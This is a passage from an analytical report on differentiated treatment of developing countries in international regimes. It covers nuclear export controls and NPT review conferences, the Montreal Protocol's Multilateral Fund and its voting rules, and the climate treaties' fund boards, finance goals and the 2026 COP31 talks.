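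The group publishes lists of sensitive goods and the conditions for selling them. Its guidelines are not legally binding, and members apply them through their own export laws. In 1992, after inspectors uncovered Iraq's secret weapons programme, the group agreed that buyers that the NPT does not recognise as nuclear-weapon states must normally accept inspections of all their nuclear activities. In 2011 it tightened the conditions for selling equipment to enrich uranium or reprocess used fuel. Both processes have civilian uses but can also produce material for a bomb.

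The Non-Aligned Movement, a group of about 120 mostly developing countries, has long complained that controls on nuclear exports restrict the trade promised in Article IV of the NPT, and that a limited group of suppliers makes the rules for everyone else. Suppliers point out that the NPT requires inspections on nuclear exports, and that a state's right under Article IV depends on keeping its promise not to build weapons. The hardest disagreement is over enrichment, because a state can follow every inspection rule, build an enrichment plant and then leave the treaty with much of what it needs for a bomb.

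The Nuclear Suppliers Group includes developing countries such as Argentina, Brazil, China, Mexico and South Africa. The group decides by consensus, so each of them can block a change in its rules. In 2008, under pressure from the United States, the group exempted India from the requirement to accept inspections of all its nuclear activities. India gained access to civilian nuclear trade while keeping its weapons and staying outside the NPT. The exemption made the treaty's bargain look less fair to non-aligned states that had given up the option of nuclear weapons.

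### The permanent extension of 1995

The NPT had a trial period of 25 years. Its parties then had to decide by majority vote whether to extend it indefinitely or for one or more fixed periods. This gave states without nuclear weapons some leverage, because they could make renewal depend on progress toward disarmament.

At the 1995 conference, Indonesia and several other non-aligned countries proposed extending the treaty for renewable periods of 25 years. Canada proposed an indefinite extension and gathered more than 100 co-sponsors, over half of the parties. South Africa, which had recently dismantled its nuclear weapons, helped arrange a compromise. The parties made the treaty permanent without a vote and in return adopted disarmament and non-proliferation goals, a stronger review process and a resolution calling for a Middle East free of weapons of mass destruction.

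The goals included a treaty to ban nuclear tests, preferential treatment for developing countries in peaceful nuclear cooperation, and adequate resources for the IAEA's technical work. None of these commitments had the force of the extension. States without nuclear weapons can still complain at review conferences or threaten to leave, but they can no longer let the treaty expire.

### The review conferences

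The parties meet about every five years to review the treaty. They adopt a final document only by consensus, and have done so at four of eleven conferences.

| Conference | Result | Main decision or obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| 1975 | Final document | General review of the treaty |
| 1980 | None | Disarmament and nuclear testing |
| 1985 | Final document | General review, with differences on testing recorded |
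| 1990 | None | A ban on nuclear tests |
| 1995 | Extension, but no review document | Permanent treaty and a package of goals |
| 2000 | Final document | Thirteen steps toward disarmament |
| 2005 | None | Agenda, earlier disarmament promises and the Middle East |
| 2010 | Final document | Action plan with 64 points |
| 2015 | None | A conference on a weapons-free Middle East |
| 2022 | None | Russia's occupation of a Ukrainian nuclear plant |
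| 2026 | None | Iran |

The 2026 conference ended on 22 May after four weeks in New York. In *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes*, Flatoff and Kimball (2026) report that the United States insisted on a sentence saying Iran could never seek or acquire nuclear weapons. Iran rejected it and objected that the draft no longer condemned US and Israeli attacks on its inspected nuclear sites. The conference president, Do Hung Viet of Vietnam, decided not to put the document forward. Chatham House's *Global cooperation on nuclear disarmament looks even further away* (2026) also names Iran as the main cause of the failure.

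Many states without nuclear weapons would have been dissatisfied even with an agreement. The draft shrank from 13 pages to eight, and the five nuclear-weapon states worked together to remove specific disarmament commitments. According to the United Nations, negotiators dropped criticism of countries expanding their arsenals. They also removed a statement that the treaty's permanent extension did not entitle anyone to keep nuclear weapons permanently. Brazil, Egypt, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and South Africa said afterwards that they had expected more flexibility from the nuclear-weapon states.

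The last three review conferences failed over disputes involving nuclear powers and regional conflicts, not over technical cooperation. These disputes prevented agreement on everything else, including what developing countries wanted. The treaty remains in force, and its next review is in 2031.

### Whether nuclear help spreads weapons

Matthew Fuhrmann, a political scientist, argued in *Spreading Temptation* (2009) that even peaceful nuclear help makes weapons more likely. He studied more than 2,000 civilian nuclear cooperation agreements that pairs of countries signed between 1950 and 2000. After he accounted for factors such as wealth and military disputes, countries with more agreements were more likely to start a weapons programme and to build a bomb. The link was strongest among countries that also faced security threats.

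Fuhrmann's explanation is that a civilian programme trains scientists and supplies equipment that a weapons programme can also use. If a military threat appears later, leaders can expect a bomb to cost less and take less time. India fits the argument well. It had scientists who had trained in the United States and a foreign reactor that made its plutonium. But Canada supplied that reactor before the NPT existed, under much weaker inspection terms than a buyer would face now.

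Critics replied in the journal *International Security* in 2010. One difficulty is that states do not receive aid at random. A government already interested in weapons has reason to seek civilian help, and suppliers may favour partners with powerful enemies. Statistical controls can reduce these problems but cannot account for a leader's private intentions. Weapons programmes are also so rare that a few disputed cases can change the results. Researchers usually count fewer than 20 states that have seriously pursued a bomb, and most countries that received civilian help never tried to build one.

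The type of help matters too. Matthew Kroenig's *Importing the Bomb* (2009) found that states were more likely to acquire nuclear weapons if they had received sensitive assistance, meaning help with weapon design, supplies of weapons-grade material, or plants for enrichment or reprocessing. That result supports strict limits on a few technologies more clearly than limits on civilian aid in general.

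Nicholas Miller challenged the broader link in *Why Nuclear Energy Programs Rarely Lead to Proliferation* (2017), which found that states with nuclear power programmes were not significantly more likely to seek weapons. Such programmes give a country more technical capacity, but they also make a secret weapons effort easier for others to detect. A country that depends on foreign fuel and parts also has more to lose from sanctions. Miller studied power programmes and Fuhrmann studied cooperation agreements, so both could be partly right.

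*Talking Peace, Making Weapons* (2014), by Robert Brown and Jeffrey Kaplow, examines the IAEA's own aid. It compares countries over roughly three decades and separates projects related to the nuclear fuel cycle, such as uranium processing, from other technical cooperation. States that received fuel-cycle help were more likely to have weapons programmes. The same problem of motive applies, since a government that wants a bomb may ask for those projects. But even if the projects did not create the desire for a bomb, they could have helped the government build one.

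In *Nuclear Nonproliferation* (2009), the US Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, reported that US government experts had reviewed 1,565 proposed IAEA projects from 1998 to 2006. They identified 43, or just under 3%, as posing some risk of spreading weapons technology. The IAEA approved 34 of those. The experts had only a title for most of the proposals, so they could have missed other risky projects.

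These studies leave out states that might have stayed outside the NPT without its offer of technology. Fuhrmann and Yonatan Lupu found in *Do Arms Control Treaties Work?* (2016) that NPT members were less likely to pursue nuclear weapons, even after allowing for differences between states that joined and those that did not. If some joined for the promise of peaceful technology, ending all nuclear aid could weaken the treaty. Closer checks on fuel-cycle projects would harm developing countries much less than ending all aid, since they use most of the IAEA's help for medicine, farming and safety.

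## The ozone treaty: equal votes, later deadlines and a fund

In the Montreal Protocol of 1987, states agreed to cut their use of chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, the part of the upper atmosphere that blocks most of the sun's ultraviolet radiation. The best known are chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), which manufacturers used in refrigerators, aerosol cans and foam. The Protocol gave developing countries later deadlines from the start. In 1990 the member states added a fund and gave developing countries half the seats on its governing committee.

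Many writers call the Protocol the most successful environmental treaty. Every UN member has joined, and the parties have phased out 99.5% of ozone-depleting substances, according to the Ozone Secretariat, the treaty's administrative office. Scientists expect the ozone layer to recover to its 1980 level by about 2040 over most of the world, and by about 2066 over Antarctica.

### Who qualifies

The amended treaty text, in the Ozone Secretariat's *Article 5*, gives special treatment to developing countries whose yearly use of CFCs and halons (chemicals for fighting fires) was below 0.3 kilograms per person when they joined or at some point before 1999. The United States used more than a kilogram per person in 1986.

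Unlike the UN's development categories, the second condition measures the activity that the treaty controls. But the first condition depends on a list of developing countries that the parties agreed, and the list is hard to change. Kuwait, Qatar and Saudi Arabia still have Article 5 status. So does China, although the United States proposed in 2023 to reclassify it as developed. Reclassification would have brought China's deadlines forward and ended its access to the fund.

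### Later deadlines

Article 5 originally gave developing countries ten extra years to meet each deadline. For some chemicals the gap grew because developed countries brought their deadlines forward. The table compares those deadlines with the dates for developing countries given in the *Assessment of the Funding Requirement for the Replenishment of the Multilateral Fund* (2026), a report by TEAP, the parties' panel of technical experts.

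| Substance and target | Developed countries | Developing countries | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Halons, full phase-out | 1994 | 2010 | 16 years |
| CFCs, full phase-out | 1996 | 2010 | 14 years |
| Methyl bromide (a pesticide), phase-out of most uses | 2005 | 2015 | 10 years |
| HCFCs (an early CFC substitute), near-total phase-out | 2020 | 2030 | 10 years |
| HFCs (a later substitute), 80% cut | 2034 | 2045 | 11 years |

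The Kigali Amendment of 2016 extended the treaty to HFCs, which do not harm the ozone layer but are powerful greenhouse gases. It splits developing countries into two groups. Most had to freeze their HFC use in 2024, but ten countries, including India, Pakistan and several rich Gulf states, have until 2028.

Article 5 also states that developing countries' capacity to meet the limits "will depend upon" finance and technology transfer. A country that has taken all practicable steps and still cannot comply for lack of this help can notify the secretariat. It remains bound by the limits, but the parties consider its case at their next meeting, and nobody can start non-compliance proceedings against it until they decide.

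### The bargain of 1987 to 1990

In the 1987 text, the parties promised to make technology and aid easier to obtain, but they created no fund and named no amount. China and India stayed out. They had more than a third of the world's people and used very few CFCs per person, but both planned to make many more refrigerators. Using CFCs in them could have undone much of the reduction elsewhere.

Both governments argued that rich countries had caused the damage and should pay to repair it. They also feared having to buy substitutes from a few Western companies that held the patents. India wanted guaranteed access to the technology, but Western governments replied that they could not give away what private firms owned.

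The United States opposed a new fund, partly because it might set a precedent for climate change, but gave way in June 1990, shortly before the parties met in London. The parties created an interim fund of $160 million for three years, to which they would add $80 million if China and India joined.

The parties agreed on technology-transfer wording close to a draft by the head of the UN Environment Programme. The United Nations' *Some Language for Consideration by the Parties Regarding Transfer of Technology* (1990) asks parties to take "every practicable step" to transfer the best substitutes on "fair and most favourable conditions". The wording did not oblige any company to share a patent, but the fund could pay for licences.

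In London, the parties also changed how they tighten limits on chemicals already in the treaty. Under the 1987 rule, a two-thirds majority had to include countries that accounted for at least half of total consumption, which favoured the largest users. The new rule requires two-thirds of the parties voting, including a majority of developing countries and a majority of the others. China joined the Protocol in 1991 and India in 1992.

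### A committee with equal sides

The treaty's Multilateral Fund has a 14-member Executive Committee that sets its policies and approves spending. Under the Ozone Secretariat's *Terms of reference of the Executive Committee*, seven members come from Article 5 countries and seven from the rest. Each side picks its own members for one-year terms, and the meeting of all the parties endorses them. The chair alternates each year between the two sides, and the other side supplies the vice-chair. Lesotho is chair and Australia is vice-chair for 2026, according to Ecolex's *Decision XXXVII/19* (2025).

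Since a 2004 decision, Africa, Asia-Pacific, and Latin America and the Caribbean have each had two of the seven seats for developing countries. The seventh rotates among those three regions and Eastern Europe and Central Asia. Serbia was a member in 2013, as the Ozone Secretariat's *Decision XXIV/22* records. Latin America and the Caribbean had a third member in 2014, 2022 and 2026, which fits a four-year cycle.

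Regional groups are a source of dispute here, as they are at the IAEA. At the parties' meeting in November 2026, Central Asian states sought to change the name and composition of the Eastern European group, according to EcoPortal's *Las Partes aprobaron una reposición de 695 millones de dólares* (2026). Other delegations said each group should settle such matters itself.

Although the two sides have equal numbers of seats, each developing country has less chance to serve than other parties do. About 144 developing countries share seven seats, so with equal turns each would serve one year in every 20 or 21. That is slightly less time than an African state would get on the Security Council. The other 54 or so parties would each serve about one year in eight. In practice, some members hardly rotate. The United States and Japan were on the committee in 2013, 2014, 2022 and 2026, and the Ozone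 Secretariat's *Decision VI/7* also lists them as members in the mid-1990s.

A country loses less by missing a turn as a member here than on many councils, because members cannot use their seats to argue for their own projects. Reed (2011), an official of the fund's secretariat, explains in the presentation *The Multilateral Fund* that the UN agencies and the World Bank present projects on the countries' behalf.

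### Who can block a decision

The committee tries to reach consensus. If that fails, a proposal needs support from two-thirds of the members voting, including a majority of those voting on each side. When all 14 vote, it needs ten votes, including at least four from each side.

| Developed votes in favour | Developing votes in favour | Total | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 4 | 11 | Passes |
| 6 | 4 | 10 | Passes |
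| 5 | 5 | 10 | Passes |
| 7 | 3 | 10 | Fails, with no majority on the developing side |
| 5 | 4 | 9 | Fails, one vote short of two-thirds |

Any five members can therefore block a proposal, as can any four from the same side, but three members cannot. Only 70 of the 1,001 possible groups of four among the 14 members come entirely from one side.

The double majority changes the result only when one side is unanimous and exactly three members of the other side join it. Under a plain two-thirds rule, seven donors and three developing countries could outvote the other four developing countries. Developing countries likewise cannot approve spending without at least four votes from the developed side. The Ozone Secretariat's *Executive Committee* describes the aim as making sure that neither donors nor recipients dominate.

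Abstentions do not count, as on the IAEA board, so a proposal passes if four developing members abstain and the other ten members vote yes.

Each member has 1/14 (7.1%) of the voting power on the Shapley–Shubik index, about 38 times as much as an elected member of the Security Council. This share would be the same under a plain two-thirds rule, so the index does not measure the protection that the double majority gives to members who vote as a bloc.

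Reed reported in 2011 that the committee had always decided by consensus, so it had not needed the voting rule in its first two decades. The rule may still have affected the bargaining, since each side knew that it could not outvote the other, but it is impossible to tell how much without any votes to examine.

### How the fund pays

Developed countries contribute to the fund according to the UN's scale for sharing its own budget, and no country pays more than 22% of the total. By 2011 the fund had received over 97% of the money they had pledged.

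The fund pays "incremental costs", the extra expense of complying with the treaty. A refrigerator factory that gives up CFCs may need new equipment, a patent licence and retrained staff. The fund can cover these costs, less any savings from the change. It provides almost all of its support as grants, and also pays for a small ozone office in each recipient's government.

For larger programmes, a country agrees to a series of permanent cuts and receives the money in instalments after independent checks. If the country misses a target, the committee can reduce the payment. By 2011, when 99% of countries were meeting their limits, the committee had reduced five of 586 instalments.

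By the end of 2025 the committee had approved $4.38 billion for 10,363 projects in 144 countries, according to TEAP. The parties set a new budget every three years:

| Period | New contributions | Money carried over and interest | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021–2023 | $475 million | $65 million | $540 million |
| 2024–2026 | $526 million | $439 million | $965 million |
| 2027–2029 | $360 million | $335 million | $695 million |

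The fund's 2024–2026 budget was its largest ever. In November 2026, the parties meeting in Kigali agreed the budget for the next period, in which new contributions are the lowest since the fund's first three years, even before allowing for inflation. allAfrica's *Rwanda: Kigali Amendment Faces Crucial Test* (2026) reports that TEAP's latest estimate of the need was $1.23 billion to $1.69 billion, so the new budget covers 41% to 57% of it.

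EcoPortal reports that many delegates thought the amount too low, while the Ozone Secretariat called it adequate. Recent spending partly supports the secretariat's view. The committee approved $138 million in 2025, according to the Multilateral Fund's *2025: a milestone year* (2025), and three years at that rate would use only about $415 million. But developing countries are just starting on HFCs, and TEAP expects that work to cost much more. Developing countries' seven seats give them equal control over how the fund spends its money, but no power to make donors contribute more.

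### Illegal production in China

All production of CFC-11, a chemical used to make foam, should have ended by 2010, apart from a few minor exemptions. In 2018 Stephen Montzka, a US government scientist, and colleagues reported in *Nature* that global CFC-11 emissions had risen by about a quarter since 2012. The Environmental Investigation Agency, a campaign group, then found 18 Chinese companies that admitted using the chemical. A 2019 study in *Nature* traced 40% to 60% of the increase to eastern China.

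The fund had agreed to pay China $150 million to close its CFC plants. The fund's inspections covered known factories, but the new CFCs apparently came from hidden ones. Scientists detected the emissions in air samples, including some from stations in South Korea and Japan. China raided producers and tightened inspections, and by 2019 global emissions had fallen to about their earlier level.

The parties have not fixed all the weaknesses. At the November 2026 meeting they failed to agree on arrangements for new monitoring stations, many of them in developing regions, or on further measures against illegal trade. Measured emissions of HFC-23, a potent greenhouse gas, still do not match what countries report.

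### Why the Protocol worked

In the 1980s a small number of companies made nearly all the world's CFCs, and the American firm DuPont made about a quarter. Governments could therefore cut production sharply by regulating a few firms. This helps explain the quick progress in rich countries, but not why more than 140 developing countries, most of which made no CFCs, also gave them up. The CFC-11 case shows that a chemical is much harder to control when small, hidden plants can make it.

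Substitutes mattered too, although the treaty was partly responsible for them. In 1987 manufacturers could already replace CFCs in most aerosols, but not in most refrigerators. DuPont announced in 1988 that it would stop making CFCs, and the prospect of a legal limit gave it and its rivals a market for alternatives. By contrast, farmers had trouble replacing methyl bromide for some crops, and developed countries kept granting themselves exemptions for years after their 2005 deadline.

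Article 4 of the treaty, in the NUS Centre for International Law's *1987 Montreal Protocol* (2019), restricts trade in the controlled chemicals with countries that have not joined. It also limits trade in some products containing them, which gave countries that exported refrigerators and electronics a strong reason to join. The threat of these restrictions did not persuade China and India to join before 1990, perhaps because they had large home markets. By November 2026, 176 of the 198 parties had ratified the Kigali Amendment, according to allAfrica's *Rwanda: Kigali Amendment Ratification Nears 90%* (2026). The amendment's trade ban starts only in 2033, so the threat of restrictions cannot be the whole reason for this support.

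The cost was modest. The $4.38 billion approved since 1991 averages about $125 million a year for all recipients together. The cost was also fairly easy to calculate, because officials could price a factory conversion and count the tonnes of chemicals it eliminated. *Financing for Climate* (2024) attributes the treaty's success partly to the fund, which paid nearly all of developing countries' net costs, and also credits the fund's governance.

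Equal seats most clearly affected funding, because donors and recipients had to agree on which costs the fund would cover and which projects it would support. Equal seats did not affect how many companies made CFCs or how easily chemists could replace them, and they do not explain the trade limits, which were already in the 1987 text.

It is impossible to tell whether China and India would have accepted a fund under donor control, because the money, the technology clause and the equal committee all came in the same 1990 package. From 1987 to 1990, the treaty offered the ten-year delay without these other concessions. Mexico, Egypt and Kenya joined on those terms in 1988, but China and India, whose future production worried the other parties most, did not.

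## Climate treaties: different duties and shared boards

The 1992 United Nations Framework Convention on Climate Change (UNFCCC) assigns countries to groups by name, whereas the ozone treaty groups them partly by how much of a chemical they used. The UNFCCC's 198 parties have negotiated two treaties under it, the Kyoto Protocol of 1997 and the Paris Agreement of 2015. Developing countries have lighter duties under all three climate treaties, and they hold at least half the seats on the boards of the main climate funds.

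### Lists fixed in 1992

Under Article 3 of the UN climate convention, countries should protect the climate according to their "common but differentiated responsibilities and respective capabilities". Responsibility is common because emissions from anywhere warm the whole planet. Negotiators argued for giving countries different duties because industrialized countries had caused most of the warming so far and could better afford to act. These two reasons do not always apply to the same countries. Qatar is rich but emitted little for most of the past century, while Ukraine is fairly poor but emitted a great deal in Soviet times.

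The convention has two lists of countries with extra duties. Annex I contains the 1992 members of the OECD, a group of mostly rich market economies, along with Russia and other former communist countries in Europe. They had to adopt policies aimed at bringing their emissions back to 1990 levels by 2000. Annex II contains only the OECD members, which must also help pay developing countries' costs. The other 155 or so parties have only general duties, such as reporting their emissions. How far developing countries carry out these duties "will depend on" the finance and technology they receive, much as under Article 5 of the ozone treaty.

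Neither Annex I nor Annex II has a threshold for income or emissions, and the other parties cannot add a country against its will. Malta and Cyprus asked to join Annex I after they entered the European Union. Turkey, which was much poorer than most other OECD members, campaigned for years to get off Annex II and succeeded in 2001.

### Targets for industrialized countries only

In 1995 the parties agreed to negotiate binding targets for Annex I countries without adding new duties for anyone else. The US Senate objected in July 1997, voting 95 to 0 for a resolution sponsored by Robert Byrd and Chuck Hagel. It stated that the United States should not sign a treaty that limited developed countries' emissions unless developing countries also took on specific commitments in the same period. It also opposed any treaty that would seriously harm the US economy.

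The resolution was not binding, but a treaty needs a two-thirds vote in the Senate, so ratification looked hopeless. Governments adopted the Kyoto Protocol five months later anyway. It set emissions targets for 37 industrialized countries and the European Community, averaging about 5% below 1990 levels for 2008 to 2012. President Clinton's administration signed it but never sent it to the Senate, and President Bush rejected it in 2001.

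Limits that bind only some countries can push emissions into others. Rahel Aichele and Gabriel Felbermayr tested this in *Kyoto and the Carbon Footprint of Nations* (2012), which compared countries with and without targets. Kyoto targets reduced a country's domestic emissions by about 7%, but did not reduce its carbon footprint, which also counts the emissions from making its imports. Countries with targets imported more of their carbon-intensive goods.

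Canada gave notice in December 2011 that it would leave the Kyoto Protocol, and left a year later. Japan, Russia and New Zealand stayed in but refused targets for its second period (2013 to 2020). The countries that accepted targets for that period produced less than 15% of the world's emissions.

### How the lists aged

The table shows carbon dioxide from fossil fuels and cement in billions of tonnes, rounded from the Global Carbon Project's estimates.

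| | On Annex I | 1990 | 2023 | Tonnes per person, 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Yes | 5.1 | 4.9 | 14 |
| European Union (today's 27 members) | Yes | 3.9 | 2.5 | 6 |
| China | No | 2.5 | 11.9 | 8 |
| India | No | 0.6 | 3.1 | 2 |
| South Korea | No | 0.2 | 0.6 | 11 |
| Saudi Arabia | No | 0.2 | 0.7 | 22 |
| World | | 22.7 | 37.8 | 5 |

China emitted half as much as the United States in 1990 but more than twice as much by 2023, when it also emitted more per person than the EU. It accounted for over 60% of the growth in world emissions over that period. Annex I countries' share of world emissions fell from about two-thirds to about one-third, so even full compliance by every Annex I country would now leave most emissions unaffected.

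The list also groups countries that have little in common. India and Saudi Arabia have the same status, although the average Saudi emits about ten times as much as the average Indian.

Developing countries reply that carbon dioxide stays in the air for centuries, so past emissions matter too. The United States has produced about a quarter of all fossil carbon dioxide since the industrial revolution, and China about 15%. This is a good argument for asking more of the United States than of China, but a much weaker one for giving China the same duties as Chad.

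### Pledges from every country

The Paris Agreement has no lists of developed and developing countries. Every party is legally bound to submit a climate plan, called a nationally determined contribution, every five years and to report on its progress. Each party chooses its own target and is not legally bound to meet it. Developed countries "should" take the lead by cutting emissions across their whole economies. An earlier draft used "shall", but the United States insisted on the change at the last moment because a binding target would probably have needed the Senate's consent.

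The Paris Agreement still gives special treatment to the least developed countries (LDCs) and small island developing states (SIDS), which may submit simpler plans and report when they are able to. It repeats the 1992 climate convention's principle of common but differentiated responsibilities but adds "in the light of different national circumstances", so a country's duties can grow as it develops.

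Most states have taken part in the Paris Agreement. According to the final draft of the political statement at the 2026 climate conference, UNFCCC's *Presidency-led Party-driven cover decision* (2026), 167 parties had submitted new national plans. Nearly two years after the deadline for first progress reports, 140 had been submitted. If countries carried out their current plans in full, the world would warm by about 2.6°C, compared with more than 4°C in some projections from before the Agreement.

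Not all of that improvement is due to the treaty, because clean energy has also become cheap. *Strengthening climate multilateralism for a new era of delivery* (Stiell, 2026) reports that more than 90% of new renewable projects cost less than their fossil-fuel equivalents. Simon Stiell, the convention's executive secretary, also concedes that progress has been "nowhere near fast or wide enough". Self-set pledges solved the participation problem that made Kyoto fail, but they let each state decide how much to do.

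### Three fund boards

Duties to pay have changed less. Under the Paris Agreement, developed countries "shall" provide finance, while others are only encouraged to. Part of the money goes through three funds whose boards reserve seats for the poorest and smallest states. The Green Climate Fund, set up in 2010, is the largest multilateral climate fund, according to its own *GCF Reform Journey*. The Adaptation Fund, which dates from 2001, pays for smaller projects such as sea walls and drought-resistant crops. The newest, which governments agreed to create in 2022, covers loss and damage, meaning harm climate change has already done.

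| | Green Climate Fund | Adaptation Fund | Loss-and-damage fund |
|---|---|---|---|
| Members | 24 | 16 | 26 |
| Division of seats | 12 developed, 12 developing | Two for each of the five UN regions, two more for Annex I countries, two more for other countries, one LDC, one SIDS | 12 developed, 14 developing |
| LDC seats | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| SIDS seats | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Term | Three years, renewable | Two years, at most two terms in a row | Three years, at most two terms in a row |
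| If consensus fails | Four-fifths of those voting, with fewer than four against on either side | Two-thirds of those present | Four-fifths of those voting |

On the two larger boards, Africa, Asia-Pacific, and Latin America and the Caribbean have three members each. One more seat goes to developing countries outside the main groups. Each group of countries chooses its own members, so there is little of the open competition seen at the Security Council. Developed countries divide their seats among themselves, and large donors usually keep a seat while small ones share.

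Every member has an alternate, often from a different country, which can let twice as many governments into the room.

Any one LDC would rarely hold a reserved seat. If the 43 LDCs took equal turns at the single three-year seat on the Green Climate Fund board, each would serve as a full member once every 129 years. The loss-and-damage board has two LDC seats, which cuts the wait to about 65 years. LDCs can also win their region's ordinary seats, and many do. The reserved seat mainly guarantees that some LDC is present and does little for any particular one.

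### Who can block a grant

All three boards try to decide by consensus. The Green Climate Fund's founding document required the board to write a procedure for cases where consensus fails, but members took until 2019 to agree on one. The lack of a procedure had hurt the fund. At a meeting in July 2018, members spent much of their time arguing over the agenda and approved no projects, and the fund's director resigned.

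When all 24 members vote under the 2019 rule, a proposal needs 20 votes in favour, so any five members can block it. Any four from the same side can also block it. The ozone fund's double majority sets the same two blocking thresholds on a committee of 14, where four members are a majority of one side. On the 24-member board, four members are only a third of a side, so a smaller share of donors or recipients can stop a decision. The LDC and SIDS members would need two other developing-country members to join them in blocking a proposal.

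The loss-and-damage board counts all votes together instead of requiring separate approval from developed and developing members. A proposal needs 21 of 26 votes, so the 14 developing-country members need support from at least seven developed-country members. Any six members can block a proposal, so the four from LDCs and SIDS need only two other members, from any group, to do so.

On the Adaptation Fund board, 11 votes out of 16 are enough to pass a proposal if everyone attends. Groups made up of developing countries hold ten seats, one short of that threshold. The eleventh vote could sometimes have come from Eastern Europe's members, which have included developing countries such as Georgia and Armenia.

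The Adaptation Fund's seat formula still refers to Annex I, a list that the Paris Agreement does not use. Parties had to settle this, among other matters, when they moved the fund from the Kyoto Protocol to the Agreement. Power Shift Africa's *COP31 resolves the Transition of the Adaptation Fund* reports that they finished the move in November 2026 after a two-year impasse. The move makes it possible for the fund to receive 5% of the proceeds from a new UN carbon market, which would give it some income that does not depend on donors.

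### Whether the seats changed who gets money

Boards with many members from developing countries have adopted several rules that those countries wanted. In 2014 the Green Climate Fund board decided to aim to give half its money to adaptation, and at least half of that to LDCs, SIDS and African states. The fund has stayed above that minimum. The loss-and-damage board set aside at least half of its first $250 million for LDCs and SIDS, and gives it all as grants.

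The Adaptation Fund pioneered "direct access", which lets a national institution run its own projects without going through the World Bank or a UN agency. Senegal's environmental monitoring centre was the first to qualify, in 2010.

It is hard to show that the reserved seats caused any of this. The Green Climate Fund's founding document, which the whole conference of the parties had approved, already mentioned the needs of LDCs, SIDS and African states and allowed for minimum shares. No fund has operated both with and without reserved seats, so researchers cannot compare the two.

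A developing-country majority on a fund's board does not guarantee that money goes where the need is greatest. Åsa Persson and Elise Remling studied the Adaptation Fund's early years in *Equity and Efficiency in Adaptation Finance* (2014). The board had discussed ranking countries by vulnerability but settled on the same limit for each, $10 million at the time. That would be about $1,000 per person in Tuvalu and six cents per person in Bangladesh. Equal limits are easy to agree on because ranking would require members to call some of their own group less deserving.

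Access to the Green Climate Fund also depends on accreditation. Before a national institution can apply, it must pass a check of its accounts, safeguards and record. The fund's Independent Evaluation Unit reviewed the fund's work in small island states in 2020 and in LDCs in 2022, and found both times that accreditation and project preparation were slow and demanding for countries with few trained staff. International organizations have handled about four-fifths of the fund's money.

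In their 2022 paper *Does Funds-Based Adaptation Finance Reach the Most Vulnerable Countries?*, Matthias Garschagen and Deepal Doshi found that the Green Climate Fund favoured vulnerable groups of countries overall, but that highly vulnerable countries with weak public institutions often had no project of their own. A seat for the LDCs as a group could not fix this, because LDCs with stronger institutions were better placed to use the money.

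Approval has been slow for everyone. When Mafalda Duarte became the fund's director in 2023, a proposal took about two years from submission to approval, and Duarte set a target of nine months.

### Promises and payments

The three boards control only a small part of climate finance. In 2022 developed countries provided or raised $115.9 billion for developing countries, according to the OECD, and only a few per cent came through multilateral climate funds. Most came from aid agencies and development banks, where donors have much more control.

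| Goal | Agreed | Due | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| $100 billion a year from developed countries | 2009 | 2020 | Met in 2022, two years late |
| $300 billion a year, with developed countries taking the lead | 2024 | 2035 | Not yet due |
| $1.3 trillion a year from all public and private sources | 2024 | 2035 | Not yet due |
| Triple finance for adaptation | 2025 | 2035 | No agreement in 2026 on a proposed $120 billion target |

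The OECD put the total at $83.3 billion in 2020, the year the first goal was due. The UNFCCC draft of 16 November 2026 states that developed countries passed $100 billion in 2022, 2023 and 2024 "by a growing margin". Developing countries dispute how much this is worth. Loans made up more than two-thirds of the public finance in 2022, and the OECD counts them at face value even though borrowers must repay them.

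The $300 billion goal caused a worse quarrel. At the 2024 conference in Baku, LDCs asked for at least $220 billion a year for themselves, and small islands asked for $39 billion. Both groups walked out of one meeting. The final text contained neither amount, and the president declared it adopted before India could object. The University of Sheffield's *COP30 in Belém* describes wide criticism that the goal has no rules for allocating the money or prioritizing the countries most in need. Those countries had reserved seats on every fund board, but the boards did not negotiate the goal.

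Donors have long wanted China and the Gulf states to contribute, but the group of states obliged to pay has not grown. The United Arab Emirates pledged $100 million to the loss-and-damage fund, and China announced in 2024 that it had provided about $24 billion to other developing countries since 2016. Both insist that such payments are voluntary.

Donors can also cancel their pledges. The United States promised the Green Climate Fund $6 billion in two rounds and paid $2 billion. In 2025 President Trump's administration cancelled the rest and gave up its place on the loss-and-damage board. The country left the Paris Agreement on 27 January 2026. That month the president also ordered withdrawal from the 1992 convention, which no state had left before. The Treasury announced the same month that the United States was leaving the Green Climate Fund and its board.

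The smaller funds are short of money too. Governments had pledged roughly $800 million to the loss-and-damage fund by late 2025 but had paid in only about half. Carbon Brief's *COP31* (2026) links to its calculation that a $20 million claim by Nepal covers 0.7% of the cost of the country's recent floods. Donors promised the Adaptation Fund $50 million at the 2026 conference, down from $135 million a year earlier (Lee, *Adaptation Fund Mobilizes $50 Million*, 2026). The fund's annual target in recent years has been $300 million.

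In *Power, Control, and the Logic of Substitution in Institutional Design* (2020), Erin Graham and Alexandria Serdaru explain this pattern by arguing that control over funding can replace control over votes. Where wealthy states cannot dominate a board, they prefer rules that let them earmark their contributions. They can also give more to institutions they do control. Equal boards may therefore have cost the funds some money, although no one can say how much donors would have given if they had controlled the boards.

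### The collapse in Antalya

The parties to the climate convention hold a yearly conference, known as a COP. COP31 opened in Antalya, Turkey, on 9 November 2026. Turkey held the presidency, while Australia led the negotiations and produced the draft texts. They hoped to end the conference with the Antalya Pact, a general political statement to accompany the technical decisions.

On 22 November, nearly two days after the scheduled close, COP31 president Murat Kurum told delegates that some parties objected and that there was no agreement on the text, according to Xinhua's *COP31 fails to reach consensus on Antalya Pact* (2026). MarineLink's *Saudi Arabia's Fossil Fuel Stance at Center of COP31 Collapse* (2026) reports that the talks had last ended without a political agreement in 2009.

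The main dispute was over the words "fossil fuels". In Dubai in 2023, countries agreed to contribute to a transition away from fossil fuels. The final Antalya draft referred to the Dubai decision as a whole but did not mention fossil fuels. It did call for carbon capture, which oil producers favour, and Goodfellow (2026) notes in *The COP We Need #7* that the draft gave it a scale of a billion tonnes and a date of 2035.

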